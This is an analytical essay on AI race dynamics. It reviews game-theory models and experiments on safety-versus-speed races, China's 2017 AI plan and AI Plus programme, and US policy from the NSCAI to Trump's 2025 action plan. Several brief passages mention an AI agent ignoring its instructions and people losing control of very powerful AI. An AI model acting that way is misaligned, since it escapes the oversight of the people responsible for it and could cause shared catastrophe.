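They wanted to find out when regulation helps. Suppose the prize is close and large, and skipping precautions makes a team 1.5 times as fast. If every team skips them, the extra speed makes up for the setbacks as long as the risk of a setback is below one third. A single reckless team does even better against a careful one, because it takes the whole prize instead of half. Teams therefore have an incentive to skip precautions until the risk reaches about 78 percent.

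Regulation therefore helps when the risk is between 33 and 78 percent, because in that range all the teams would be better off being careful but end up reckless. At higher risks they are careful anyway, and at lower risks Han and colleagues think regulation would do harm by slowing progress. When the prize is far off, careful teams tend to do well because the steady gains along the way matter more.

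The advice to leave low-risk races alone depends on whose benefits count. Han and colleagues measure welfare by the average payoff to the players. A 30 percent chance of disaster could be a good bet for the developers and a terrible one for everybody else, so a regulator who has to protect the public shouldn't rely on these percentages.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models states that can either deploy a technology now or wait until they understand it better. In the 2013 model, a tie is the most dangerous situation, because neither side can take precautions without falling behind. *Safety Not Guaranteed* finds that this depends on how hostile the rivals are and how capable the trailing state is. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the trailing state is weak, the trailing state does not use the risky technology unless it catches up. If they are very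 hostile and the trailing state is fairly capable, it uses the risky technology to try to get ahead, and the shared risk falls once it has caught up.

They also find that making a technology safer can fail to reduce the danger, or even increase it. A state that was holding back its most dangerous system may use it once it has become somewhat safer, just as some drivers speed up because they are wearing seat belts. *The IAEA Solution*, a related draft by Stafford and Trager (2022), describes a deal in which the trailing state gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Both sides can have reason to keep such a deal without anyone forcing them to, depending on the size of the gap between them.

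### Racing or pacing

After Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for "pacing the frontier" in September 2026, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) asked when companies would slow down without being forced to. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* models two companies that can change speed at any time while knowledge about safety improves at a steady rate. There is no risk unless the more advanced company gets ahead of that knowledge, in which case both companies face a chance of a disaster that ends their profits for good. They think their results might also apply to the United States and China.

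The companies race if the danger is low and hold back if it is high. At intermediate levels of danger, both outcomes are stable, so each company's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. They can then end up racing even though both would do better by holding back.

Suppose racing makes both companies' profits grow by 20 percent a year, and safety knowledge advances at half of racing speed. If both companies slow to the pace of safety knowledge, their profits grow by 10 percent a year. Slowing down is then better for both only if racing carries more than roughly a 10 percent risk of disaster each year. Most people would want companies to stop long before the risk got that high. The threshold is so high because the companies count only their lost profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that companies that also cared about harm to society would hold back more easily.

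They find that secrecy makes pacing harder, because a company that can hide its progress until it releases a product can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. In the 2013 model, information is dangerous, but each team chooses only once and can use information about its rival only to decide how many corners to cut. Companies that choose repeatedly can also use it to check that a rival is still holding back, so the 2013 finding is a poor argument for secrecy between governments that are trying to agree on a slower pace.

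*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) examines when two states would choose to pause work on superintelligence purely out of self-interest. It assumes that racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers. Two of the seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely.

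Both states pause if they fear catastrophe enough, and both race if they fear losing more than they fear catastrophe. Between these extremes, each state may be willing to pause only if it trusts the other to do the same, or the leader may pause while the trailing state uses the opportunity to overtake it. Someone who thinks the United States and China would each pause if they trusted the other should put most of their effort into verification, while someone who thinks the trailing state would race regardless has to change what that state wants or can do.

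Greater fear of catastrophe has the same effect here as lower enmity in the 2013 model. The new element is that a state can only pause or race, which is why trust becomes so important. Roussel and colleagues argue that this fear is growing, citing open letters and polls, including a finding that 64 percent of Americans oppose developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe. But a mutual pause depends just as much on what China's leaders fear, which American polls don't measure.

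### People playing the race

Unlike the players in some models, real people are not fully rational, so some researchers have observed how they behave in a race. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) analyzed the choices of 338 people who played in pairs. In each round, a player chose either safe development, which moved them one step, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and gave a higher immediate payoff. The game had a 20 percent chance of ending after the fifth round and after each later round.

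A player who won or tied could still suffer a setback. The chance of one grew with the share of unsafe choices the player had made, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group. The prize was large enough to make this a dilemma. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), which reports on language models playing the same game, gives the prize as 100 points, while a single round paid at most 2.4.

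People did not play more safely with a maximum risk of 90 percent than with 60 percent, although Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that they would. People with a greater taste for risk were also no more likely to choose unsafe development. The best predictor of an unsafe choice was the rival having made one in the previous round.

The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. Players who were behind tended to choose unsafe development more often, but this result was barely statistically significant after adjusting for first-round choices (p = 0.048) and not significant without that adjustment (p = 0.113). Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns after their original predictions had failed, so another experiment should test them.

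Every player in the experiment had a rival. Without a comparison group that faced no competition, the experiment can't show whether the race caused the players' choices. Setbacks hurt only the player who had taken the risks, and people might be more or less careful if their choices could also ruin the other player.

### Intelligence Rising

Intelligence Rising is a role-playing game about the development of advanced AI. Two of its four teams play governments, such as those of the United States and China, and the other two play technology companies. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reports on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, totalling almost 200 hours.

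Each turn, a team decides what research to do and may take two policy actions of any kind. It doesn't know what the other teams have chosen, and it can keep its own choices secret. A facilitator then decides what happens. The research leads toward AI that would change the world as much as farming or the steam engine did. At the end, a dice roll usually helps determine whether things go well.

In the games, companies almost always raced each other when all research was public. They told governments that safety was important but often gave it low priority in their own work. Several teams often reached the most advanced AI in the same final turn. Players usually split into an American and a Chinese bloc, and the losing bloc often used military force to stop the other from deploying its AI.

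Teams found it difficult to cooperate. Many began negotiating only near the end, when they had too little time to find terms that suited both governments, and some broke the agreements they did make. In one example, a Microsoft team signs a treaty limiting research and then continues the research in secret. Cooperation had the best prospects when teams recognized the problem early, built trust over years and agreed on strict verification. Running the games made Gruetzemacher and colleagues much more worried that an AI race could lead to war.

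That worry may be justified, but the games are weak evidence for it. Even if half of them had ended in war, this would not make a real war 50 percent likely. Players don't lose their homes or jobs when they attack another country, and they know the game will be over in a few hours. The three facilitators also designed the game and helped write the paper. They built it so that companies would get ahead of any government that did not act early, so it is unsurprising that governments were usually too slow. The facilitators filled in their report forms for only 17 of the 43 games and otherwise relied mostly on memory.

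The players were not typical of the people who would make these decisions. In at least 25 games, most players worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so. None of the in-person games took place in China. The games probably reveal more about how people interested in AI risk imagine Chinese leaders than about how Chinese leaders would act.

Such games are better suited to finding problems than to estimating how likely they are. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (2019), an early paper on the game, proposed using it to explore plausible futures, find important decisions and educate people. Theft of models or research secrets was among the most common events in the games, and a laboratory can improve its security in response without knowing how often such thefts would happen in reality.

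### How well the model fits the United States and China

The 2013 model treats each competitor as a single team, but the United States and China each have several leading AI companies. When everyone's capability is public, the closest competitor matters most. For a leading American company, that is probably another American company, because the best Chinese models are months behind.

Enmity may be higher between countries than between companies in the same country, and Armstrong and colleagues mention different levels of enmity as a possible refinement. Suppose an American rival is 0.05 behind the leader with enmity 0.25, and a Chinese rival is 0.3 behind with enmity 0.9. The leader could maintain safety of 0.33 if the Chinese company were its only rival, but competition from the American company lowers that to 0.2. The leader would therefore be no safer if China left the race. This supports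 Ó hÉigeartaigh's view that the race to AGI is mostly among American companies, and it means that an agreement with China might achieve little unless the US government also restrained American companies.

The race also has no obvious finish line. Developers in both countries keep releasing new AI systems, and a company that loses one round can win the next. Losing a round does fairly little harm, which in the 2013 model means low enmity and more safety. This would change if a round gave the winner a decisive strategic advantage. Nobody knows in advance which round that would be, or whether there will be one, so a government that takes the idea seriously has reason to treat every round as if it were decisive.

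In the model, a disaster harms all teams equally. This fits the worst case, in which people lose control of a very powerful AI, but many smaller accidents would mostly harm the country where they happened. A shared disaster makes the race more dangerous because the trailing team cannot escape the leader's mistakes by staying out. If the leader's failure left the trailing team no worse off than the leader's success, the trailing team would have less reason to step in, and the leader could choose safety of up to 1 − *e* + *D*. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.4, that is 0.8, compared with 0.5 when the disaster is shared.

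The most doubtful assumption may be that more safety always means less performance. In a LessWrong discussion of the paper, a commenter suggested that teams might need some safety for their AI to be effective in the real world. For example, a company would struggle to sell an AI agent that ignores its instructions. If each unit of safety reduced performance by only half as much, the leader could be twice as safe without losing its lead, up to the maximum safety level of 1. Other precautions, such as holding back a finished model for three months of testing, do take time, and a race would threaten these most.

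The United States is trying to widen its lead over China, partly by restricting chip exports. In the model, a larger lead allows more safety, and advocates of a large American lead also say it would allow more time for safety work. But the same measures could make China more afraid of losing, which corresponds to greater enmity in the model. If the lead doubles from 0.2 to 0.4 and enmity doubles from 0.4 to 0.8, the leader's safety stays at 0.5. The leader in the model also uses its lead to be careful, whereas a real company could use it to win more customers.

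## China's 2017 plan and the programme that followed

Outsiders can't measure how much a government would mind coming second in AI, but they can examine its plans and spending. China's best-known plan is the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which the State Council released on 20 July 2017. Much of the work was already under way. Since 2025, China's leaders have put more emphasis on using AI across the economy.

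### What the State Council planned

In the plan, translated in full by DigiChina as *China's 'New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan'* (2017), the State Council called AI "a new focus of international competition" and said that China should gain a first-mover advantage. It also acknowledged that China had produced few original results in basic theory, had too few top researchers and lacked high-end chips.

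The plan has three stages:

| By | China's position | Core AI industry (yuan a year) | Related industries (yuan a year) | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | In step with the most advanced countries | Over 150 billion | Over 1 trillion | First ethical norms and regulations in some areas |
| 2025 | World-leading in some technologies and uses | Over 400 billion | Over 5 trillion | First AI laws and a capacity to assess AI security |
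| 2030 | World-leading overall and the main center of AI innovation | Over 1 trillion | Over 10 trillion | More complete laws and ethical norms |

The yuan figures are targets for gross output (everything an industry sells, including sales to other industries), not a budget. One trillion yuan was worth about $150 billion at the time. The State Council did not say how much the government would spend. It told officials to use existing funds and draw in private investors, and it expected the market to supply most of the money. The main research commitment was a "megaproject", a large state program for basic theory and widely useful technologies.

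The planners did not know which technologies would matter most. Their list of eight key technologies includes swarm intelligence and virtual-reality modeling, and it puts natural language processing last, although the list may not be ranked. Google researchers had published the transformer, the design behind today's large language models, a month before the plan came out.

Military-civilian integration is one of the plan's six main tasks, but it gets a single paragraph. The State Council wanted AI to support command decisions, war simulations and defense equipment. It also wanted universities, companies and military manufacturers to stay in regular contact so that technology could pass between civilian and military use. The armed forces make their own plans, so the short passage doesn't show that military AI was a low priority.

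In its 2017 plan, the State Council said it wanted AI to be "safe, reliable, and controllable", and it told officials to study legal liability, protect privacy and test AI systems for security. It expected job losses to be the main concern in the near term and social ethics to matter more later. It also wanted AI to help the state predict unrest and track changes in public mood. A government can therefore strengthen what it calls AI safety while also increasing its control over citizens.

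The Ministry of Science and Technology was responsible for day-to-day work, under a high-level group overseeing science reform. In November 2017 the ministry assigned fields to leading companies: self-driving cars to Baidu, smart cities to Alibaba, medical imaging to Tencent and speech to iFlytek.

### What led to it

For decades, China had used state programs to catch up in technology. In March 1986, four senior scientists wrote to Deng Xiaoping, worried that China would fall behind as the United States and Europe spent heavily on new technology. Deng approved what became the 863 program, named after the year and month of the letter. It covered seven fields, and its computing work included "intelligent computers", partly inspired by Japan's Fifth Generation project. Chinese researchers soon turned to more conventional parallel machines.

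In *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (2018), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding compares the AI plan with China's earlier push in biotechnology. The 863 program spent about 1.5 billion yuan on biotechnology between 1986 and 2000. Yet Ding reports that China accounted for only 2.5 percent of the new molecules discovered from 2007 to 2015, compared with 56.3 percent for the United States. Long-term state support helped to build an industry, but it did not quickly put China ahead in basic discoveries.

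American policy also influenced China's approach. After the Pentagon announced a strategy in 2014 for keeping its military edge through new technology, the Chinese military put more money into AI. The Obama administration began publishing reports on AI in October 2016, and some analysts noticed similarities between them and the Chinese plan, which Washington later saw as a threat. Ding thinks China may have used American strategy as a reference point, but warns that Americans may be too ready to assume that Chinese officials see events the way they do.

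The best-known explanation for the plan is that it was a response to AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind program that plays Go, a game invented in China. AlphaGo beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol in March 2016. In May 2017 it beat Ke Jie, the Chinese player ranked first in the world, and the Chinese government restricted coverage of the match. Kai-Fu Lee, an investor who once ran Google's business in China, called AlphaGo's victories China's "Sputnik moment" in his 2018 book *AI Superpowers*. Ding notes that two professors who had advised on the plan had already used the phrase.

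Ke Jie's defeat came too late to have started the planning. The government had added AI to its list of science megaprojects in February 2017, and in March the premier mentioned AI in his annual work report for the first time. AlphaGo's earlier match against Lee Sedol is a more likely trigger. Within weeks of it, Chinese military thinkers held a workshop on its lessons for command decisions, and Chinese internet searches for "artificial intelligence" jumped. But the government had already launched "Internet Plus", a related programme for bringing digital technology into industry, in 2015. AlphaGo probably made AI more urgent for officials who already wanted to support it.

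The comparison with Sputnik also makes the episode sound more like a contest between governments than it was. The Soviet state launched Sputnik on a military rocket, while a company in London built AlphaGo.

Triolo and Goodrich (2018) point out in *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* that Chinese companies had invested heavily in AI well before the government set any targets. Local governments were also acting before the national plan came out. Tianjin announced a $5 billion AI fund a month earlier.

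### The early assessment and the results

In 2018, when many news reports described an AI arms race, Ding estimated that China had about half of America's AI capability. On his index, China scored 17 out of 100 and the United States 33. He averaged each country's share of the world total in four areas: hardware, data, research and commercial activity. China led only in data, which would have needed more than four times the weight of each other area for the two countries' scores to be equal.

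Ding called the index a first attempt. He used the number of mobile phone users to measure data because he could not find comparable figures for data itself. Having more phone users turned out to be less of an advantage than it seemed, because the developers of large language models relied mostly on text from the internet.

Ding also disputed the idea that Beijing directed everything. Ministries competed for control of AI policy, while companies, universities and local governments pursued their own interests. A 2016 plan had given four agencies a role in developing the AI industry, but the State Council's plan put the new implementation office under the science ministry alone. By the time the office opened, 15 government bodies were involved. The industry ministry published its own three-year plan in December 2017.

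By official counts, China has beaten the plan's output targets. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state think tank, put the core AI industry at more than 400 billion yuan in 2021, which met the 2025 target four years early. The industry ministry put it above 1.2 trillion yuan in 2025, which would mean China reached the 2030 target five years early.

These figures may reflect differences in definition as much as growth. Ding started from an estimate of roughly 15 billion yuan for 2017 by the research firm iiMedia. Reaching 400 billion yuan four years later would require almost 27-fold growth, so the two estimates probably cover different things. Nobody has drawn a firm line between "core" and "related" industries, and officials with a target to meet have a reason to define "core" broadly.

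China arguably met its broader goal for 2025 of leading the world in some technologies and uses. In March 2026, Chinese developers had made seven of the 28 highest-scoring language models on one index, according to Caixin's *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026). China also had its first AI regulations by 2025, but it had not solved the shortage of high-end chips that the State Council identified in 2017.

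It is harder to say how much of this success came from the plan, because the targets can show whether the industry grew but not how large it would have been without them. Government support provided research funding, training and early customers, but Chinese firms had strong commercial reasons to invest in AI anyway. DeepSeek, the Chinese AI company best known abroad, grew out of a hedge fund.

### From the plan to AI Plus

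The Politburo, the Communist Party's second-highest decision-making body, held a study session on AI in April 2025. At these sessions, an expert usually gives a lecture and Xi Jinping gives a speech. They provide no money, but officials look to them for direction. Xi wanted China to become self-reliant in AI, including in chips and basic software, and to concentrate on practical uses. He also said that AI brought new kinds of risk and called for systems to monitor the technology, warn of danger and respond to emergencies.

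Four months later, the State Council issued detailed instructions for "AI Plus", which had begun as a slogan in the government's 2024 work report. The instructions cover science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. For example, factories are to use AI in design and production, and schools are to try AI teaching assistants. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, translated the full text into English as *Opinions of the State Council on Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025).

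In AI Plus, the State Council aims for the adoption rate of "new generation smart terminal devices and intelligent agents" to exceed 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. It did not specify whether it meant a percentage of people, companies or machines. Smart devices include phones, cars and watches, so China might come close to these targets as people replace their old phones, even if factories change little. People often misread the targets. The Star's *China's five-year plan emphasises 'orderly' AI development amid global tech volatility* (2026), for example, describes the aim as integrating AI into 90 percent of China's economy.

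AI Plus has no overall budget. The State Council promised more financial support, long-term investment and government purchases, and told officials to share the risks of investing in AI. It put the National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning agency, in charge of coordination. The science ministry had run the 2017 plan, and the change fits a programme aimed more at using AI than at research.

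Ministries then made the general instructions more specific. CSET's *Implementation Opinions on the “AI + Manufacturing” Special Initiative* includes an order to select 1,000 companies as examples for others. It also promotes the use of three to five general-purpose AI models in manufacturing. In the energy sector, officials want AI to predict equipment failures and take over dangerous work in coal mines, according to CSET's *Implementation Opinions*.

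In March 2026, the National People's Congress, China's legislature, adopted a national five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 that made AI Plus part of the country's main economic program. Martin Chorzempa, an economist who assessed the plan in DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), counted 52 mentions of AI, up from six in the previous plan.

The five-year plan orders work on chips, computing centers, training data and more efficient models. Officials are to study whether very large computing clusters are feasible, according to the translation in EUCLERA's *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*. Governments will also buy computing services. The plan gives companies more say in state research because Chinese universities make many discoveries that businesses never use, the translator Ben Murphy explains. He calls the plan "long on aspirations and short on specifics".

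State support comes through many smaller channels. Charles Sun, a researcher at Yale, told DigiChina that the finance ministry has proposed giving Chinese products a 20 percent price advantage in government bids. Some data centers that use Chinese AI chips have reportedly had their electricity costs cut by up to half. Such incentives can lead companies to do what Beijing wants while pursuing their own commercial interests, but they could also lead all of them to adopt a technology that turns out to be a poor choice.

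Beijing also wants to waste less computing power. Local governments had rushed to build data centers without checking whether anyone needed them. Kendra Schaefer, a China technology analyst, notes that only about 28 percent of Chinese computing had moved to the cloud, compared with about 60 percent in the United States. Many organizations run their own small data centers, which use scarce chips less efficiently. She thinks American export controls have pushed China to use its computing power more efficiently.

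Readers differed on the plan's tone. Chorzempa noticed its military metaphors and its talk of "fierce international competition", and the government promises in it to take "extraordinary measures" to support important technologies. Caixin found the government's tone on AI "remarkably subdued". Both descriptions are reasonable, because the plan is ambitious about what AI can do for Chinese industry and about reducing China's dependence on other countries, but contains no promise of a machine that will surpass people in every field.

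### Whether China is racing to AGI

People who think China is trying to reach AGI first can point to companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek, whose founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said he wants to build it. They can also cite the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, which Song-Chun Zhu, a computer scientist who had returned from California, founded in 2020 with government support. William Hannas, an analyst at CSET, has long argued that Americans pay too much attention to language models and overlook Chinese work on other routes to AGI, including AI modeled on the brain.

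Some official texts also support this view. The 2017 plan included research on combined human and machine systems whose learning and reasoning would "approach or exceed human intelligence levels". In April 2023 the Politburo said China should take the development of general AI seriously, and the current five-year plan encourages researchers to explore "pathways" toward it.

*Promethean Rivalry* (2025), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, argues that a race for AI supremacy is already under way and that the United States has no better option than to extend its lead. But the report is mainly about military power, surveillance, genetics and catastrophic risks. Evidence that China wants to lead in these areas does not show that its government has decided to try to reach AGI first.

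The argument that China is not racing to build AGI rests on what its leadership asks officials to do. AI Plus has targets for adopting AI but none for AGI. The government's 2026 work report, which sets priorities for the year, does not mention AGI. The five-year plan mentions it only briefly, and the Chinese term it uses can simply mean AI with many uses. Johanna Costigan, a writer on Chinese technology, concludes in DigiChina that Beijing sees AGI as worth exploring over the longer term but doesn't want the whole country to chase it.

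A government might hide its real aims, so public documents can't settle the question. They are still better evidence than speeches, because officials across China use them to decide what to build and whom to fund. If Xi wanted most of the country's AI resources to go toward AGI, he would undermine that goal by continuing to tell those officials to put AI in factories and hospitals.

Spending is harder to interpret because much of it would be useful for both practical applications and AGI. A large computing cluster, for example, can run customer-service software or train a more capable model. China is also short of advanced chips, which may partly explain its focus on practical uses. The shortage makes it difficult to tell whether the government doesn't want an AGI race or can't yet compete in one.

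The available evidence suggests that Chinese leaders put industrial use of AI first, while some Chinese companies pursue AGI. An official AGI target with a date and a large budget would be strong evidence against this, as would a single state project that pooled the country's chips. If chips become plentiful and Beijing still spreads them across ordinary businesses, scarcity was probably not the main reason for its current policy.

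How Beijing treats rules that slow its own companies down matters in judging whether China is giving up safety to get ahead. Even a large AGI project would not prove that it is.

### Domestic safety rules

China regulates AI services more directly than one might expect if its government cared only about winning. Under rules that took effect in August 2023, a company must pass a security assessment and register its model before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion. Regulators had registered 302 such services by the end of 2024. Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated content.

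These checks take up developers' time, and Beijing has kept them despite the competition with the United States. However, many of them are meant to control political content. Companies must prevent their models from producing material that threatens the state or goes against "core socialist values". The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so a model can pass an *anquan* test because it avoids forbidden subjects, even if nobody has checked whether it could help someone make a biological weapon.

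Regulators have also made concessions to industry. The April 2023 draft of the generative AI rules required companies to guarantee that their training data was accurate. The final version requires them to take effective steps to improve its accuracy. The change may have been meant to help Chinese firms catch up with ChatGPT, but it is not clear evidence of racing, because the original requirement was nearly impossible to meet.

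Angela Zhang, a law professor, writes in DigiChina that Chinese regulators usually let a new technology spread and step in once a serious problem appears. This approach can work when early mistakes are small enough to correct, but it would work poorly for an AI system whose first serious failure was a catastrophe.

A Chinese government-backed safety framework published in September 2025 covers loss of control over AI and its misuse to make weapons, but the law does not require companies to follow it. CNAS considers China's safety culture weak despite the country's many regulations, and sees this as a greater danger than its lack of agreements with other countries. That criticism is about how people behave inside companies and laboratories, so counting regulations cannot confirm or refute it.

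The 2023 rules apply to services offered to the public in China. Their most important gap is that they exempt systems that companies develop and use only internally. A laboratory could therefore train a highly capable model and use it for its own research without registering it. If Beijing required safety tests before such training or internal use, and enforced them even when an American company was ahead, that would be much better evidence that competition had not displaced safety.

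## How winning became US policy, 2016 to 2025

In 2016 the Obama White House wrote about AI mainly as a matter of research, jobs and public services. In 2025 the Trump White House announced that the United States was in a race for global dominance in AI and had to win it. The most thorough case for this change came from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), a group of executives, technologists and former officials that Congress set up in 2018. The Commission wanted the United States to win, but also to hold safety talks with China.

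### Before the Commission

Obama's advisers did not treat China as a threat in AI. In *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, published in October 2016, they advised the government to track progress in other countries. A companion plan for federal research included a chart showing that China had overtaken the United States in journal articles about deep learning, the technique behind most modern AI, and presented this as a sign that research was becoming more international. The advisers also thought long-term worries about superintelligence should have little influence on current policy.

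The Pentagon was more suspicious. In January 2018 its Silicon Valley office published a study of Chinese technology investment by Michael Brown and Pavneet Singh, who estimated that Chinese investors had taken part in 10 to 16 percent of American venture capital deals from 2015 to 2017. A small stake in a start-up can let an investor see its technology, but the government's screening of foreign investment mostly covered takeovers. In August 2018 Congress extended the screening to some smaller stakes. Manuel, Singh and Paine (2019) wrote that China "systematically extracts advanced technology from the West", both by theft and by legal means such as investment.

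In January 2018, Defense Secretary Jim Mattis published a National Defense Strategy that put competition with other states, above all China and Russia, ahead of terrorism as the main US security concern. He listed AI among the technologies needed to win future wars and promised to invest broadly in its military uses.

Trump followed in February 2019 with an executive order on "Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence". He told agencies to give AI priority in their research budgets, open more government data and computing power to researchers, and avoid rules that would needlessly slow AI down. He also told them to plan how to protect America's advantage from "strategic competitors and adversarial nations", a phrase that obviously covered China without naming it. The order provided no new money. *A Strategy for Competition and Cooperation*, a chapter of NSCAI's final report,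 criticized the government for praising AI leadership in speeches and memos but spending little on it.

### The Commission and its members

Congress created the Commission through the defense act for fiscal year 2019. According to NSCAI's *Preface*, the Commission had to recommend how the country could use AI for national security and defense, and to study subjects including competitiveness, research funding, ethics and the risks of military use. Members of Congress, the defense secretary and the commerce secretary chose the 15 commissioners, according to The Washington Times (2021).

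Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired the Commission. His vice chair was Robert Work, who as deputy defense secretary had led the Pentagon's 2014 effort to keep its military edge through new technology. Among the other commissioners, Safra Catz ran Oracle, Andrew Jassy ran Amazon's cloud business, and Eric Horvitz and Andrew Moore held senior posts at Microsoft and Google. All four companies sold cloud computing, and the Commission later recommended a national research system that would use a lot of it. Academic researchers were short of computing power, so this may have been good advice, but some commissioners worked for companies that could profit from it.

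The Commission began work in early 2019 and sent Congress recommendations along the way. It unanimously approved its final report on March 1, 2021 (Datanami, *National Security Commission on AI Releases Final Report to Congress*, 2021).

### What the Commission claimed

Schmidt and Work told Congress in *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair* that America was "not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era". They called China an AI peer in many areas and a leader in some. In its *Final Report Executive Summary*, the NSCAI warned that China could become the world leader within a decade if current trends continued. It conceded elsewhere that the United States still led on most indexes.

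The Commission expected AI-enabled cyberattacks, drone swarms and missiles to move too fast for people to stop without AI. It also thought that advances in AI build on one another, so the country that gets them first gains a lasting advantage. It saw the contest as one between political systems, because China was using AI to watch and repress its citizens and other governments might copy it. Inside Defense noted that the Commission approached most of the report's findings "through the lens of competition with China".

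The Commission wrote a great deal about winning but never said what would count as a US victory. Its clearest benchmark was staying at least two generations ahead of China in chips. It also wanted the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to be "AI-ready" by 2025, which meant shared data systems, trained staff, faster purchasing and less money for weapons of little use in a war fought with AI. The executive summary does not mention AGI, and the commissioners wrote that the contest was "not like the space race to the moon".

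### What it asked for and what it got

Schmidt and Work described the $40 billion they wanted for AI research as "a modest down payment" and expected the government to spend hundreds of billions in the coming years. They compared the spending with the interstate highway system, to which Congress committed $10 billion in 1956, or about $96 billion in 2021 dollars. The main recommendations had mixed results.

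| Recommendation | Result |
|---|---|
| About $35 billion to rebuild American chip manufacturing | Congress provided $39 billion for factories in 2022, within a larger chip program |
| $32 billion a year for non-defense AI research by 2026 | Spending stayed far lower, and a group of senators endorsed the same target in May 2024 |
| Shared computing power and data for researchers | The National Science Foundation started a pilot in January 2024 |
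| A Technology Competitiveness Council led by the vice president | Biden did not create one |
| A Digital Service Academy to train government technologists | Congress had not founded one by 2025 |
| Limits on selling chipmaking tools to China, in step with the Netherlands and Japan | Washington tightened its controls in October 2022, and both allies followed in 2023 |
| A public statement that only people may authorize the use of nuclear weapons | The Pentagon put one in its 2022 review of nuclear policy |

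The Commission's influence on these policies is hard to determine. According to the American Institute of Physics (AIP), Congress set up the chip program and a national AI research initiative in a defense act that became law on January 1, 2021. The Commission's final report came out two months later. The Commission had already sent Congress proposals, some of which went into the act, but chipmakers and their allies in Congress also wanted subsidies. By the time lawmakers debated the funding, a chip shortage was shutting car factories, which gave them a reason to act that had little to do with AI.

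The lobbying firm Lewis-Burke put the chip funding at $52.2 billion. In August 2026 federal auditors found that the Commerce Department had still not met all of the program's requirements, according to Manufacturing Dive.

Congress did less about many of the other proposals. In the defense act for fiscal year 2022, it told the Pentagon to report on its response to the Commission's recommendations, according to Stanford HAI's *Summary of AI Provisions from the National Defense Authorization Act 2022*. One analyst at CNAS (2021) called the act "a solid first step" but wanted stronger measures on recruiting talent and on research infrastructure. The Commission had called the shortage of skilled people the government's worst AI problem. It wanted more visas and green cards for foreign experts, but these are much harder to get through Congress than money for factories.

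### Safety talks with China and Russia

The NSCAI warned in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare* that competition could make military AI more dangerous, because countries might feel pressure to field untested systems or to build weapons that react too quickly for people to supervise. Its own deadline of 2025 added to that pressure. The Commission also asked for more testing, partly because it thought commanders would refuse to use weapons they did not trust.

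The chapter proposed regular talks with China on preventing accidental escalation, like those Washington already held with Russia. China had resisted such talks for nearly a decade, but Chinese experts had recently joined unofficial discussions about the safety of military AI, which the commissioners took as a hopeful sign. They also wanted a separate dialogue on science and technology, including subjects such as climate change, public health and intellectual property. NSCAI's *A Strategy for Competition and Cooperation* (2021), which gave detailed instructions for carrying out the chapter, explained that keeping the two dialogues separate would protect the military talks from other political quarrels.

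The Commission wanted Russia and China to promise, as the United States would, that only people could authorize the use of nuclear weapons. Although nobody could check such promises, the Commission thought they would help, because a government less afraid of a rival's automated launch system has less reason to build its own.

Yet the Commission opposed a treaty banning autonomous weapons, partly because nobody could check compliance with that either. Inspectors would need to see the code inside a weapon, which no military would allow, and governments had not even agreed on what counts as autonomous. The Commission added that Russian and Chinese commitments to a ban "likely would be empty ones". The most likely explanation for the different treatment is that a ban would have taken away weapons the Pentagon wanted. By contrast, American policy already required the president to authorize any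 nuclear strike, so the United States would give up nothing by saying so, even if its rivals lied.

The Commission also judged, on limited evidence, that Russia and China probably lacked safety procedures as strict as the Pentagon's. It had some direct evidence about Russia, which had sent poorly performing robotic vehicles into combat in Syria. Its judgment about China rested largely on Beijing not having published equivalent rules, but a country can keep such rules secret.

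Some of the Commission's proposals found support. In 2022, Britain and France joined the United States in a statement on keeping human control of nuclear launches, according to War on the Rocks' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability*. Xi agreed to similar language with Biden in November 2024. The Commission may not have been the first to make this case, since the American policy was older than its proposal. Its warnings about escalation also repeated points that arms control experts had made to its representatives in November 2020, according to Arms Control Association's *AI Commission Warns of Escalatory Dangers*.

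### Biden's memorandum and Trump's plan

In his National Security Memorandum on AI of October 2024, Biden kept the Commission's two main aims of staying ahead in AI and adopting it faster for national security. He told agencies to recruit foreign AI experts, help developers protect their secrets from foreign spies and buy AI more quickly.

He also gave safety a large role. The Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute had 180 days to begin voluntary tests on at least two frontier models before their release, to look for capabilities that could threaten national security. The National Security Agency was to build up classified testing for cyber risks, and the Energy Department for nuclear ones. A companion framework barred agencies from some uses of AI, such as removing people from decisions about nuclear weapons. Biden's officials argued that clear limits would speed up agencies' adoption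 of AI, because civil servants who don't know what the rules allow tend not to act.

Trump returned to office in January 2025 and on his first day revoked Biden's main executive order on AI, which had required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. Three days later he ordered his staff to write a plan for keeping America dominant in AI. They published *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan* in July. It compared the contest to the space race, a comparison the Commission had rejected.

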